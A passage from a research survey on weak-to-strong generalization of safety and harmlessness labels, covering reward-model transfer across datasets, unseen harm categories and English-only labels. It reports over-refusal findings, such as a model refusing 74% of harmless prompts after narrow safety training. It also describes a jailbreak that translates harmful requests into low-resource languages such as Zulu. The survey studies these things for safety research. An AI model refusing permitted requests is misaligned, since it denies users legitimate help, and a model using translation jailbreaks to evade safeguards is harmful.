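RAVEN had the highest PGR in every row, but the size of the benefit varied. On the image datasets, more than half of the improvement came from averaging three supervisors, and over 80% of the gap remained. On ImageNet-C with retrained supervisors, RAVEN reduced the number of students that did worse than their supervisors from 14 to 2, although many of the others gained almost nothing. On Amazon reviews, averaging didn't help, and the improvement came from the learned weights and warm-up.

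On harmlessness, RAVEN raised the student's win rate under shift from 61.38% to 64.04%. This gain is much larger than the difference between the two plainly trained students, but it depends on the same judge and doubtful baselines. RAVEN also recovered more with the shift than without it, more likely because of the extra training data than because of any benefit from unfamiliar labels.

### When supervisors agree on the wrong answer

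RAVEN treats agreement between supervisors as a sign that a label is right, and this fails if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two supervisors each misjudge a share *p* of harmful answers as harmless, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, then gives the share that both misjudge:

both wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

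If two supervisors each misjudge 20% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of those answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%. A warm-up on examples where the supervisors agree would keep all of these shared errors.

Language models do share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. RAVEN's supervisors usually have the same architecture and training data, so their errors might overlap even more. In separate image experiments, Jeon and colleagues used supervisors with different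 architectures or training data, and RAVEN still beat plain training, with average PGRs of about 10%.

Shared errors are a particular concern when supervisors trained for helpfulness label harmlessness data, because that training could lead all of them to prefer an answer that complies with a dangerous request. If they do, RAVEN will treat the pair as an easy example and train the student on the wrong answer first. Learning how much weight to give each supervisor can't correct this, because they all give the same wrong label.

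## Harmlessness reward models tested on other datasets

Jeon and colleagues studied supervisor shift, whereas Le and colleagues studied deployment shift, in which the student must judge unfamiliar data. The study by Le and colleagues is the closest direct test of whether safety judgements learned from weak labels carry over to new data.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

Le and colleagues used three harmlessness preference datasets.

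| Dataset | Pairs to train the supervisor | Pairs to train the student | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 21,127 | 21,127 | 2,298 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13,437 | 13,437 | 1,222 |
| RAIL | 3,931 | 3,931 | 973 |

It is unclear what the RAIL labels measure. Le and colleagues cite *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) for this dataset, but that paper contains no paired answers. It describes a framework for scoring AI behaviour on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy, transparency and inclusivity, and applies it to a record of the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations. If the labels reflect all eight dimensions, some answers may have been preferred for reasons that have little to do with harm.

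For each dataset, the researchers trained a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model in the usual way, using no examples from the other two datasets. They then tested all three models on all three test sets.

The researchers used two pairs of models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. With three training datasets and two unfamiliar test sets for each, the two pairs gave 12 transfers. The researchers ran everything three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also ran the same experiment on three helpfulness datasets, for 24 transfers in all.

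### Three measures of transfer

Because the gap between supervisor and ceiling model was sometimes too small here for a stable PGR, Le and colleagues add three measures in plain percentage points. If S is the dataset used for training and T is a new dataset, then

raw gain = student's accuracy on S − supervisor's accuracy on S

absolute gain = student's accuracy on T − supervisor's accuracy on T

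net transfer score = absolute gain − max(0, supervisor's accuracy on S − student's accuracy on S)

The last term penalizes the student only if it does worse than its supervisor on the data it was trained on, so a method can't score well by sacrificing performance on familiar data to improve on new data.

The Qwen student trained on RAIL illustrates the penalty. On RAIL itself, the supervisor scored 89.31% and the student 88.80%, a raw gain of −0.51 points. On Anthropic Harmless, the supervisor scored 67.75% and the student 69.28%, an absolute gain of 1.53 points. Subtracting the 0.51-point loss on RAIL gives a net transfer score of 1.02.

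If the raw gain is zero or positive, the net transfer score equals the absolute gain, so it doesn't measure how much of a matched gain survives. A student that gains three points on familiar data and nothing on new data gets a score of zero, and so does one that gains nothing on either. None of the three measures uses a ceiling model, so they also don't show how much improvement was possible.

### Results for four training methods

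The study compares four ways of training the student. Plain training on the weak labels and training with the confidence loss both come from Burns and colleagues. Le and colleagues propose a third, ANCHOR, which limits how far training can change the student's internal representations.

The fourth is SEAM, from Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue it's risky to let a strong model correct its supervisor's labels, because a model not yet trained to be safe may confidently prefer a helpful answer to a harmless one. In SEAM, the strong model only supplies reasoning. It picks from 11 principles, such as protecting privacy and obeying the law, and writes out how they apply to the two answers. It adds principles one at a time until they no longer make its preference more certain. The weak model uses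 this reasoning to choose the label. SEAM then discards the half of the examples with the least informative reasoning.

The table gives each student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in the study. Rows marked "matched" show the raw gain, and the others show the absolute gain.

| Models | Trained on | Tested on | Plain | Confidence loss | SEAM | ANCHOR |
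|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic | Anthropic (matched) | 3.09 | 3.26 | −6.66 | 3.39 |
| Llama | Anthropic | PKU | 1.97 | 3.11 | 4.50 | 2.62 |
| Llama | Anthropic | RAIL | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama | PKU | PKU (matched) | 4.91 | 5.08 | 7.94 | 5.49 |
| Llama | PKU | Anthropic | 2.65 | 2.61 | 1.64 | 3.43 |
| Llama | PKU | RAIL | 2.26 | 2.47 | 6.27 | 4.62 |
| Llama | RAIL | RAIL (matched) | 1.03 | −1.34 | −5.14 | 1.44 |
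| Llama | RAIL | Anthropic | 2.44 | 0.79 | −4.74 | 2.62 |
| Llama | RAIL | PKU | 2.04 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | Anthropic | Anthropic (matched) | 1.48 | 0.05 | −14.71 | 1.48 |
| Qwen | Anthropic | PKU | 2.05 | −1.72 | 5.40 | 0.49 |
| Qwen | Anthropic | RAIL | 0.52 | −0.51 | −1.54 | 1.65 |
| Qwen | PKU | PKU (matched) | 0.82 | 1.23 | 3.36 | 2.21 |
| Qwen | PKU | Anthropic | 1.35 | −0.39 | −8.49 | 1.43 |
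| Qwen | PKU | RAIL | 1.85 | 1.54 | −2.67 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | RAIL | RAIL (matched) | −0.51 | −0.82 | −10.28 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | RAIL | Anthropic | 1.53 | 1.88 | −10.79 | 1.40 |
| Qwen | RAIL | PKU | 1.72 | 3.93 | 1.07 | 2.46 |
| Average | | Matched | 1.8 | 1.2 | −4.2 | 2.3 |
| Average | | New data | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 2.0 |

With plain training on harmlessness data, students beat their supervisors in 11 of the 12 transfers and tied in the other. Their average gain was almost as large on new data as on matched data. Le and colleagues emphasise that students can look successful on matched data and then fail to transfer, but that rarely happened in this setting.

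However, a student's gain on the dataset it was trained on poorly predicted its gain on any particular other dataset. The Llama student that improved on Anthropic Harmless did not improve on RAIL. Similarly, the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 1.48 points there but only 0.52 on RAIL, or about five more correct answers out of 973. The Qwen student trained on RAIL did slightly worse than its supervisor on RAIL but better on both other datasets.

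The confidence loss made transfer less reliable. Students trained with it gained in eight of the 12 transfers and lost in four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it gave the Qwen student a larger matched gain than plain training did, but that student fell below its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless. Choosing a training method by its matched score is therefore risky.

SEAM's results were inconsistent. The Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 14.71 points below its supervisor on that dataset but gained 5.40 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. General principles may produce labels that suit some datasets and contradict others. The output format may also have contributed. Le and colleagues trained the student to output a score, whereas Li and colleagues, who reported good results on six datasets, had it state its choice in words.

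ANCHOR was the only method with a gain in every transfer, but it beat plain training by only 0.3 points on average. It did 0.7 points better than plain training with Llama and 0.1 points worse with Qwen. In five of the 12 transfers, the gain Le and colleagues print for ANCHOR differs by up to 0.92 points from the gain calculated from their accuracies. With the printed gains, the average advantage would be 0.4 points.

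It is hard to say which of these differences are larger than chance. The study's standard deviations across the three runs are all between 0.19 and 0.77 points for harmlessness, but 40 of the 108 are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is odd for separate training runs. The 12 transfers for each method also come from only six student set-ups, so they aren't independent. Plain training produced 11 gains and no losses, which is fairly good evidence that students usually stay ahead of their supervisors, but a gain of half a point in a single row means little.

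### How much of the loss comes from weak labels

A student can do badly on new data and still outperform its supervisor, because the supervisor also gets worse. The Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 90.83% on that dataset but only 79.24% on RAIL, which still counts as a gain of 2.26 points over its supervisor's 76.98%.

To find out how much of such a shortfall comes from the weak labels, Le and colleagues add a reference model, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels for the *new* dataset. For this student, the reference is trained on RAIL, whereas the ceiling model is trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The student's shortfall then has two parts:

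total shortfall = (reference − ceiling model) + (ceiling model − student)

All three accuracies are for the new dataset. The first part of the loss is transfer difficulty, which remains even if every training label is correct. The second is the extra loss from using weak labels.

On RAIL, for example, the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 83.25%, the ceiling model 87.46% and the reference 91.98%. The student fell 8.73 points short of the reference, with 4.52 points due to transfer difficulty and 4.21 to weak labels.

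That is an unusually large share for weak labels. Across all 24 transfers, students with plain training trailed the reference by an average of 6.37 points, of which Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 to weak labels. The other 5.22 points would remain under correct labels. These averages combine helpfulness and harmlessness, but the study's accuracies allow separate calculations:

| Transfers | Total shortfall | Transfer difficulty | Weak labels |
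|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| 12 helpfulness | 9.7 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 harmlessness | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Harmlessness judgements seem to transfer much better than helpfulness judgements, but this is partly because models trained on the other two harmlessness datasets did better on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Even the small Llama supervisor scored 93.62% on that test set after training on RAIL, compared with 85.92% after training on more than three times as many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Noisy training labels or a test set that differs from the training data could explain this. The reference is therefore not an upper limit on this dataset, and the resulting negative shortfalls lower the average. For the eight transfers to Anthropic Harmless and RAIL, transfer difficulty averages 5.9 points and weak labels add 0.7.

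Most of the loss on new data would therefore have occurred even with a perfect supervisor, which would have recovered about one point on average. A researcher who tested only the student might wrongly attribute the whole loss to its labels.

Tests on matched data can understate how much weak labels hurt performance. On matched harmlessness data, students with plain training trailed the ceiling model by 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.0 on new data. This difference is weak evidence at best, because more than half of the 1.0-point gap comes from two transfers, both involving the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless.

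The split is also approximate. The datasets differ in size as well as content, so a model trained on RAIL may do worse on Anthropic Harmless partly because it saw fewer examples. That part of the gap would count as transfer difficulty, although more data might fix it.

### Representation anchoring

ANCHOR, short for representation anchoring, is based on a hypothesis about why transfer fails. A pretrained model already represents text in ways that are useful for judging many kinds of answers, but training on a single dataset may shift these representations towards features that predict preferences only in that dataset. For instance, if the less harmful answers in one dataset were mostly short apologies, a student might learn to represent brevity and apology at the expense of harm.

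The method keeps a frozen copy of the strong model as it was before training on weak labels. Both the student and the copy process each answer, and each produces a hidden state for every token (a word or part of a word). A hidden state is the list of numbers with which the model represents that token internally. The anchoring loss is the average squared difference between the two models' hidden states in the final layer, counting only the tokens in the answer and adding the results for the two answers in a pair. The student then learns by minimising

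total loss = preference loss + λ × anchoring loss

The preference loss trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. Setting λ to zero gives plain training, while at a very high λ the student would barely move from its starting point and would learn little about preferences. The frozen copy slows training and uses more memory, but developers can discard it afterwards.

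*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) had already protected hidden states in another way, by continuing to train the reward model on text generation while it learned to score answers. This improved accuracy on various unfamiliar tasks when the training labels came from people. If most of the drop in accuracy on new data remains even with correct labels, a remedy for ordinary reward models might also help weakly supervised ones.

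Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, which sets the strength of the anchor. They chose the lowest, 0.0001, based on its validation accuracy on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, and used it everywhere. In a later check, it also did best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so an even weaker anchor might have worked better.

### Controls for simply training less

An anchored student changes less during training, so its gains might come from milder training in general. Le and colleagues tested several simpler ways to limit change:

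- Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out data from the training dataset stops improving.
- Reduced capacity halves the size of the small set of added weights that training adjusts.
- Weight interpolation trains the student normally and then keeps only part of the change, such as 75%.
- L2-SP penalises changes to the model's weights, where ANCHOR penalises changes to its hidden states.

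Most of these comparisons used students trained on HelpSteer3. The table gives the Llama student's gains over its supervisor. For weight interpolation and L2-SP, it includes only the version of each with the best average on new data.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (matched) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Reduced capacity | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
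| Weight interpolation, 75% | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| L2-SP | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every control improved transfer, so milder training explains part of the benefit, but none matched ANCHOR on both new datasets. A further test suggests that ANCHOR preserves useful information. The researchers froze the trained students and fitted a linear classifier to their hidden states, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier was 59.95% accurate with the anchored student's hidden states and 55.06% accurate with the plainly trained student's. On UltraFeedback, the difference was less than one percentage point.

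The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 is a counterexample. With ANCHOR, it gained 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, where it had roughly matched the supervisor with plain training.

For harmlessness, the only control tested was weight interpolation, using the Llama student trained on RAIL. Keeping 75% of the weight change gave smaller gains than plain training on both new datasets. ANCHOR did slightly better than plain training on Anthropic Harmless. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Le and colleagues report a gain of 2.37 points for ANCHOR against 2.04 for plain training, but the first figure is one of those that conflict with their accuracies, which imply a gain of only 1.72. The evidence for ANCHOR is therefore much stronger for helpfulness than for safety.

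### Stored answers and mixed shifts

The harmlessness results measure preference accuracy on stored pairs of answers, so they don't show whether a two-point gain would lead to fewer harmful responses from a chatbot. Accuracy also doesn't measure a reward model's confidence, so a student could keep its accuracy on new data while becoming much more confident in its errors. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) measured both accuracy and calibration under distribution shift, where calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

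Le and colleagues ran one test closer to practical use, in which reward models picked the best of four candidate answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. Llama students trained with ANCHOR were 2.22 points more accurate than those with plain training, averaged over three training datasets. But this test, too, covered only helpfulness.

The other main limitation is that prompt sources, answer styles and annotator instructions all change at once between datasets. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers only had to pick the more harmful answer, while annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of each pair separately. "Harmless" is also a broad label. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, notes that earlier research treated problems such as stereotyping and toxicity separately, each with its own methods.

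Some errors on a new dataset may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. If two sets of annotators would label the same pair differently, no student could match both sets of labels. The Llama ceiling model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores only 64.88% on Anthropic Harmless. The cause could be unfamiliar harms, an unfamiliar style or a different idea of harm, and researchers can't separate these using accuracy alone. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar harms, they would have to leave one type of harm out of the training data while keeping the prompt source and labelling rules the same.

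## Harm categories missing from the training labels

Safety labels can't cover every kind of harm, so a student model will eventually face dangerous requests of a kind its supervisor never labelled. Experimenters can simulate this by leaving one kind of harm out of training and then testing on it.

### Leaving out one category at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the examples in a dataset by type of harm and choose one category to leave out, such as chemical and biological weapons.
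2. Remove that category from the supervisor's training data, from the examples the supervisor labels and from the ceiling model's training data. Add examples from other categories so that the training sets stay the same size.
3. Train all three models and score them on the missing category alone.
4. Restore the category, leave out the next one, and repeat until each has been left out once.

Each round gives a PGR for one unseen kind of harm. A fourth model, the same strong model trained with correct labels for every category, helps by separating the drop in performance due to the missing category from the drop due to weak labels. Le and colleagues used a reference model for the same purpose.

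All the models should start without safety training, because a developer's training may already have covered the missing category. Removing the category from pretraining is rarely practical, so a model may know a lot about chemical weapons without having seen any safety labels about them. This suits the test, because weak-to-strong generalization depends on what the student already knows.

### Finding overlaps between categories

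A request for malware that steals personal data involves both malware and privacy. If it stays in the training data under "malware", privacy violations are no longer an unseen harm. Overlaps like this are common. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a taxonomy of safety risks, notes that profane or disturbing language may also qualify as hate speech or violence.

Researchers who delete everything labelled "privacy" also have to search the remaining examples for privacy violations. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the language models Claude and Gemini check 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two that were flagged. The same check found no misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal activity.

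Another precaution is to design the test categories separately from the training categories. In *Shieldstral* (2026), one broad training category for crime corresponds to three test categories: property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes. This makes it harder for a model to score well by memorising training labels. But the two sets cover similar harms, so this precaution doesn't test the model on unseen harms.

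### Counting harmless requests that a model refuses

A model can look safe on an unseen harm just because it refuses too many requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of its responses that were unsafe fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although all the training prompts were political. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Qwen3-8B also had safeguards before this training, so the other harms were probably not new to it.

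The test set for a missing category should therefore include harmless requests on the same topic. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless. In a separate comparison, they added harmless requests from such pairs to the training data. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. A test with only harmful requests would show just the drop of about four points, but if correct refusals and correct answers count equally, the model's score rose from 79.5% to 91.8%.

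The effect on a PGR can be even larger, as in this made-up example:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Average | 77.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

On harmful requests alone, the student's PGR is 100%. On the average of the two rates, it is −33%.

### Training on a single kind of harm

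Del Pinal and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the leave-one-out procedure, but with labels from a stronger model. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but not safe, and trained it on 500 examples of helpfulness and 500 of safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for "broad" models, but only harassment or only illegal activity for "narrow" ones.

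A 405-billion-parameter model wrote the safe answers, following one of four written ethical codes. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful, averaged over the four codes, on a category that the researchers had screened out of the narrow training data.

| Narrow training | Missing category | Before safety training | Narrow models | Broad models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 39.3% | 10.1% |
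| Illegal activity | Misinformation | 90.7% | 20.5% | 9.1% |

Narrow training achieved about 67% of the improvement seen in models trained on all the categories in the first case, and 86% in the second. So a model can become much safer about a harm without seeing any labels for it. But the narrow models still gave harmful answers two to four times as often as the models trained on all the categories.

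The models trained on illegal activity did even better on chemical and biological requests, giving harmful answers to only 9.0%, slightly fewer than the broad models. But Del Pinal and colleagues had screened those training prompts for misinformation, not for chemical or biological content. One of their chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party drugs, which could equally count as illegal activity. Overlap between the categories may therefore explain some of this result.

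The study also didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests. The helpfulness examples make blanket refusal less likely, but the results from López-Ávila and colleagues show why it needs checking.

### Harms that are rare in training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared harms that were common in training with rare ones. They trained chatbots on pairs of answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed copy of the model as a reference.

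Kumar and colleagues took their training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF had only picked the safer of two answers, so 82.2% of the preferred answers were still unsafe, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840.

Standard DPO uses the pairs in random order. The staged method uses them in three stages of increasing difficulty, starting with pairs where the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. The model produced by each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

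The researchers trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in safeguards had been removed, then tested them on three benchmarks of harmful requests. They counted a category as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training prompts. The last two columns show the share of harmful responses.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Standard DPO | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
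| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| **All common categories** | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
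| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All rare categories** | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |

With standard DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in rare categories and 16.5% in common ones. The staged method reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts on average under either method, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the improvement.

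Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the staged method helped most with rare categories, where harmful responses fell by 22.2 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for common ones. But both rates fell by about three quarters. The common group also includes prompts that were not clearly harmful. With those excluded, the staged method reduced the common rate from 13.8% to 2.3%, a larger proportional drop than for rare categories. The method therefore made the models safer overall but left rare categories at a disadvantage.

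Rarity may not cause that disadvantage. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and drew no harmful responses. Illegal activity was among the most common, yet its rate of harmful responses under standard DPO was nearly the same as malware's. Political campaigning and professional advice may have high rates because many such requests look harmless. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need to vary the number of examples in one category and keep everything else the same.

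Each model was also trained on some malware pairs, roughly 155 (2.1% of about 7,400). That may be enough to teach a model to refuse malware requests, so these results can't show what happens when the training data has no malware pairs.

The study shows that testing on data similar to the training set can reveal little about how a method performs on new data. The staged method improved accuracy by only one to three points on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but it reduced harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9% on average across the three benchmarks.

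### Whether different harms share a mechanism

If a model produces different kinds of harmful content in much the same way, training against one kind might also reduce the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, investigated this by pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had disabled, then gave each weight *W* a score:

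score = *W* × (rate at which the loss changes with *W*)

The loss is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. A negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

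To test transfer, the researchers chose which weights to prune using prompts about one kind of harm, excluding any that also involved a second kind, and tested the pruned model on the second. Pruning weights chosen with malware prompts, for example, also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Transfer was strong between almost all pairs of categories. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect.

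The pruned models refused harmless requests more often, including questions about financial advice. But harmful output also fell when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, so over-refusal can't fully explain the drop.

These results make it plausible that safety training generalises to unseen harms, because different harms share a mechanism that training could change. They don't prove that it does, since Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove, whereas training on one kind of harm might change different weights. For example, training could teach a model to refuse harassment without affecting the shared weights.

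The shared mechanism may also partly come from broad safety training. Harmful output was much easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that had received such training than in models that had only been pretrained. A student trained on labels for only a few harms might not develop the same mechanism.

The experiment also concerns producing harmful content rather than judging it. Pruned models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the results provide little evidence about whether a reward model that learns to judge one kind of harm will judge another correctly.

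### What benchmark categories measure

A leave-one-out test is informative only if the categories measure different things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 models responded to HarmBench, one of several safety datasets in the HELM Safety leaderboard.

Their method, item response theory, comes from research on exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a test item is

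P(pass) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates safer from less safe models, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers compared versions with one tendency per model against versions with several by measuring how well each predicted held-out results.

The best version with a single tendency had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. Using separate tendencies for HarmBench's seven harm categories reduced the error to 0.255. Grouping the items into three types (direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) worked almost as well, at 0.258. The form of a request may therefore matter as much as its subject, so a leave-one-out test should keep the mix of forms similar across categories.

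Models that ranked high on one harm category tended to rank high on the others, but not always. Excluding copyright, the correlations between these rankings were often between 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright had weaker correlations with the other categories, from 0.34 to 0.64, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. Poor transfer to copyright would therefore be weak evidence that a student had failed to learn about harm in general.

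High correlations don't show that training on one category improves another, either. Developers with thorough safety training may simply cover every category.

Stewart and colleagues also found that three of HELM Safety's four datasets of harmful requests were saturated, meaning nearly all the models passed nearly all the items. Average pass rates were 92% to 94% on Anthropic's red-team prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 67% on HarmBench. If a supervisor and a ceiling model both score above 90%, the gap between them is too small to measure PGR reliably. A saturated test can still be useful if the supervisor is much weaker than the models on the leaderboard.

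Small categories cause a similar problem. HarmBench has 25 harassment items, so changing one answer moves a model's score in that category by four percentage points. Researchers should therefore average the scores across categories before calculating an overall PGR.

### What can be inferred about weak labels

No published study appears to have removed a harm category from a weak supervisor's labels and then tested the student on that category. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained students on weak harmlessness labels, but its training and test data came from a random split of one dataset, so both should contain much the same harms.

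Theory alone can't settle the question. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes a student that perfectly reproduces its supervisor's labels but learns nothing useful about the examples left unlabeled. Whether a real student does better depends on how it represents the data and how it is trained.

The experiments with better labels suggest that a ceiling model would become much safer on a missing category, but not as safe as a model trained on that category. We do not know how much of this improvement a weakly supervised student would recover.

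Systematic errors in the labels could greatly reduce how much of the performance gap the student recovers. If a supervisor recognises harassment mainly by its insults, the student might learn to look for insults, which wouldn't help it spot a polite request for a nerve agent. But if the student already has a general concept of harm from pretraining, imperfect labels for a few categories might be enough to point it to that concept. PGR should be much lower on missing categories than on those in the training data if the student learned surface features such as insults, and similar on both if it used the general concept.

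## English-only safety labels tested in other languages

Safety labels written only in English leave out every other language, even if they cover every type of harm. Two early studies of how far safety carries over from English seem to contradict each other.

### Two early findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate AdvBench's 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent each translation to GPT-4, translated the reply back into English, and had people label it as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the English requests, but with 53% of those in Zulu and 43% of those in Scots Gaelic. The rates were lower in Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%), mainly because about two thirds of those replies were unclear.

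These four are low-resource languages, meaning little text in them is available for training. The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four, so the attacker gets four tries at each request. The same calculation gives 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones.

The second study, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), found much better transfer. It trained models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not. It then gave them prompts in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

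The findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can avoid toxic continuations by choosing milder words or changing the subject. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise what the user wants, even if the request contains no offensive words. A model that politely explained how to build a bomb would fail a refusal test, but its answer might get a low toxicity score.

The two studies also tested different languages. Perspective API doesn't support low-resource languages, so the toxicity study included none comparable to Zulu. Li, Yong and Bach measured the change in toxicity after training, while Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 only after its safety training, so GPT-4 might have been even less safe in Zulu beforehand. Because GPT-4's training data isn't public, the GPT-4 study isn't a strict test of English-only labels.

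### MultiJail and XSafety

Two tests from 2023 are still in wide use. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues) introduced MultiJail, and *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues) introduced XSafety. Each test has one set of prompts in ten languages.

| | MultiJail | XSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per language | 315 | 2,800 |
| Languages in both | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali |
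| Other languages | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Javanese | Spanish, French, Hindi, Russian, Japanese, German |
| Main source | Anthropic's red-team prompts | A Chinese safety benchmark |
| Translation | Native speakers | Google Translate, then two rounds of professional proofreading |

MultiJail is closer to a pure test of refusal than XSafety, which also includes biased statements, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and multiple-choice questions about physical safety. A high unsafe rate on XSafety can therefore have causes other than a failure to refuse.

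Both tests showed large safety gaps between English and other languages in the models of the time. On MultiJail, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of English prompts and an average of 10.16% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. On XSafety, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and 37.4% in Bengali.

### Self-distillation with four training languages

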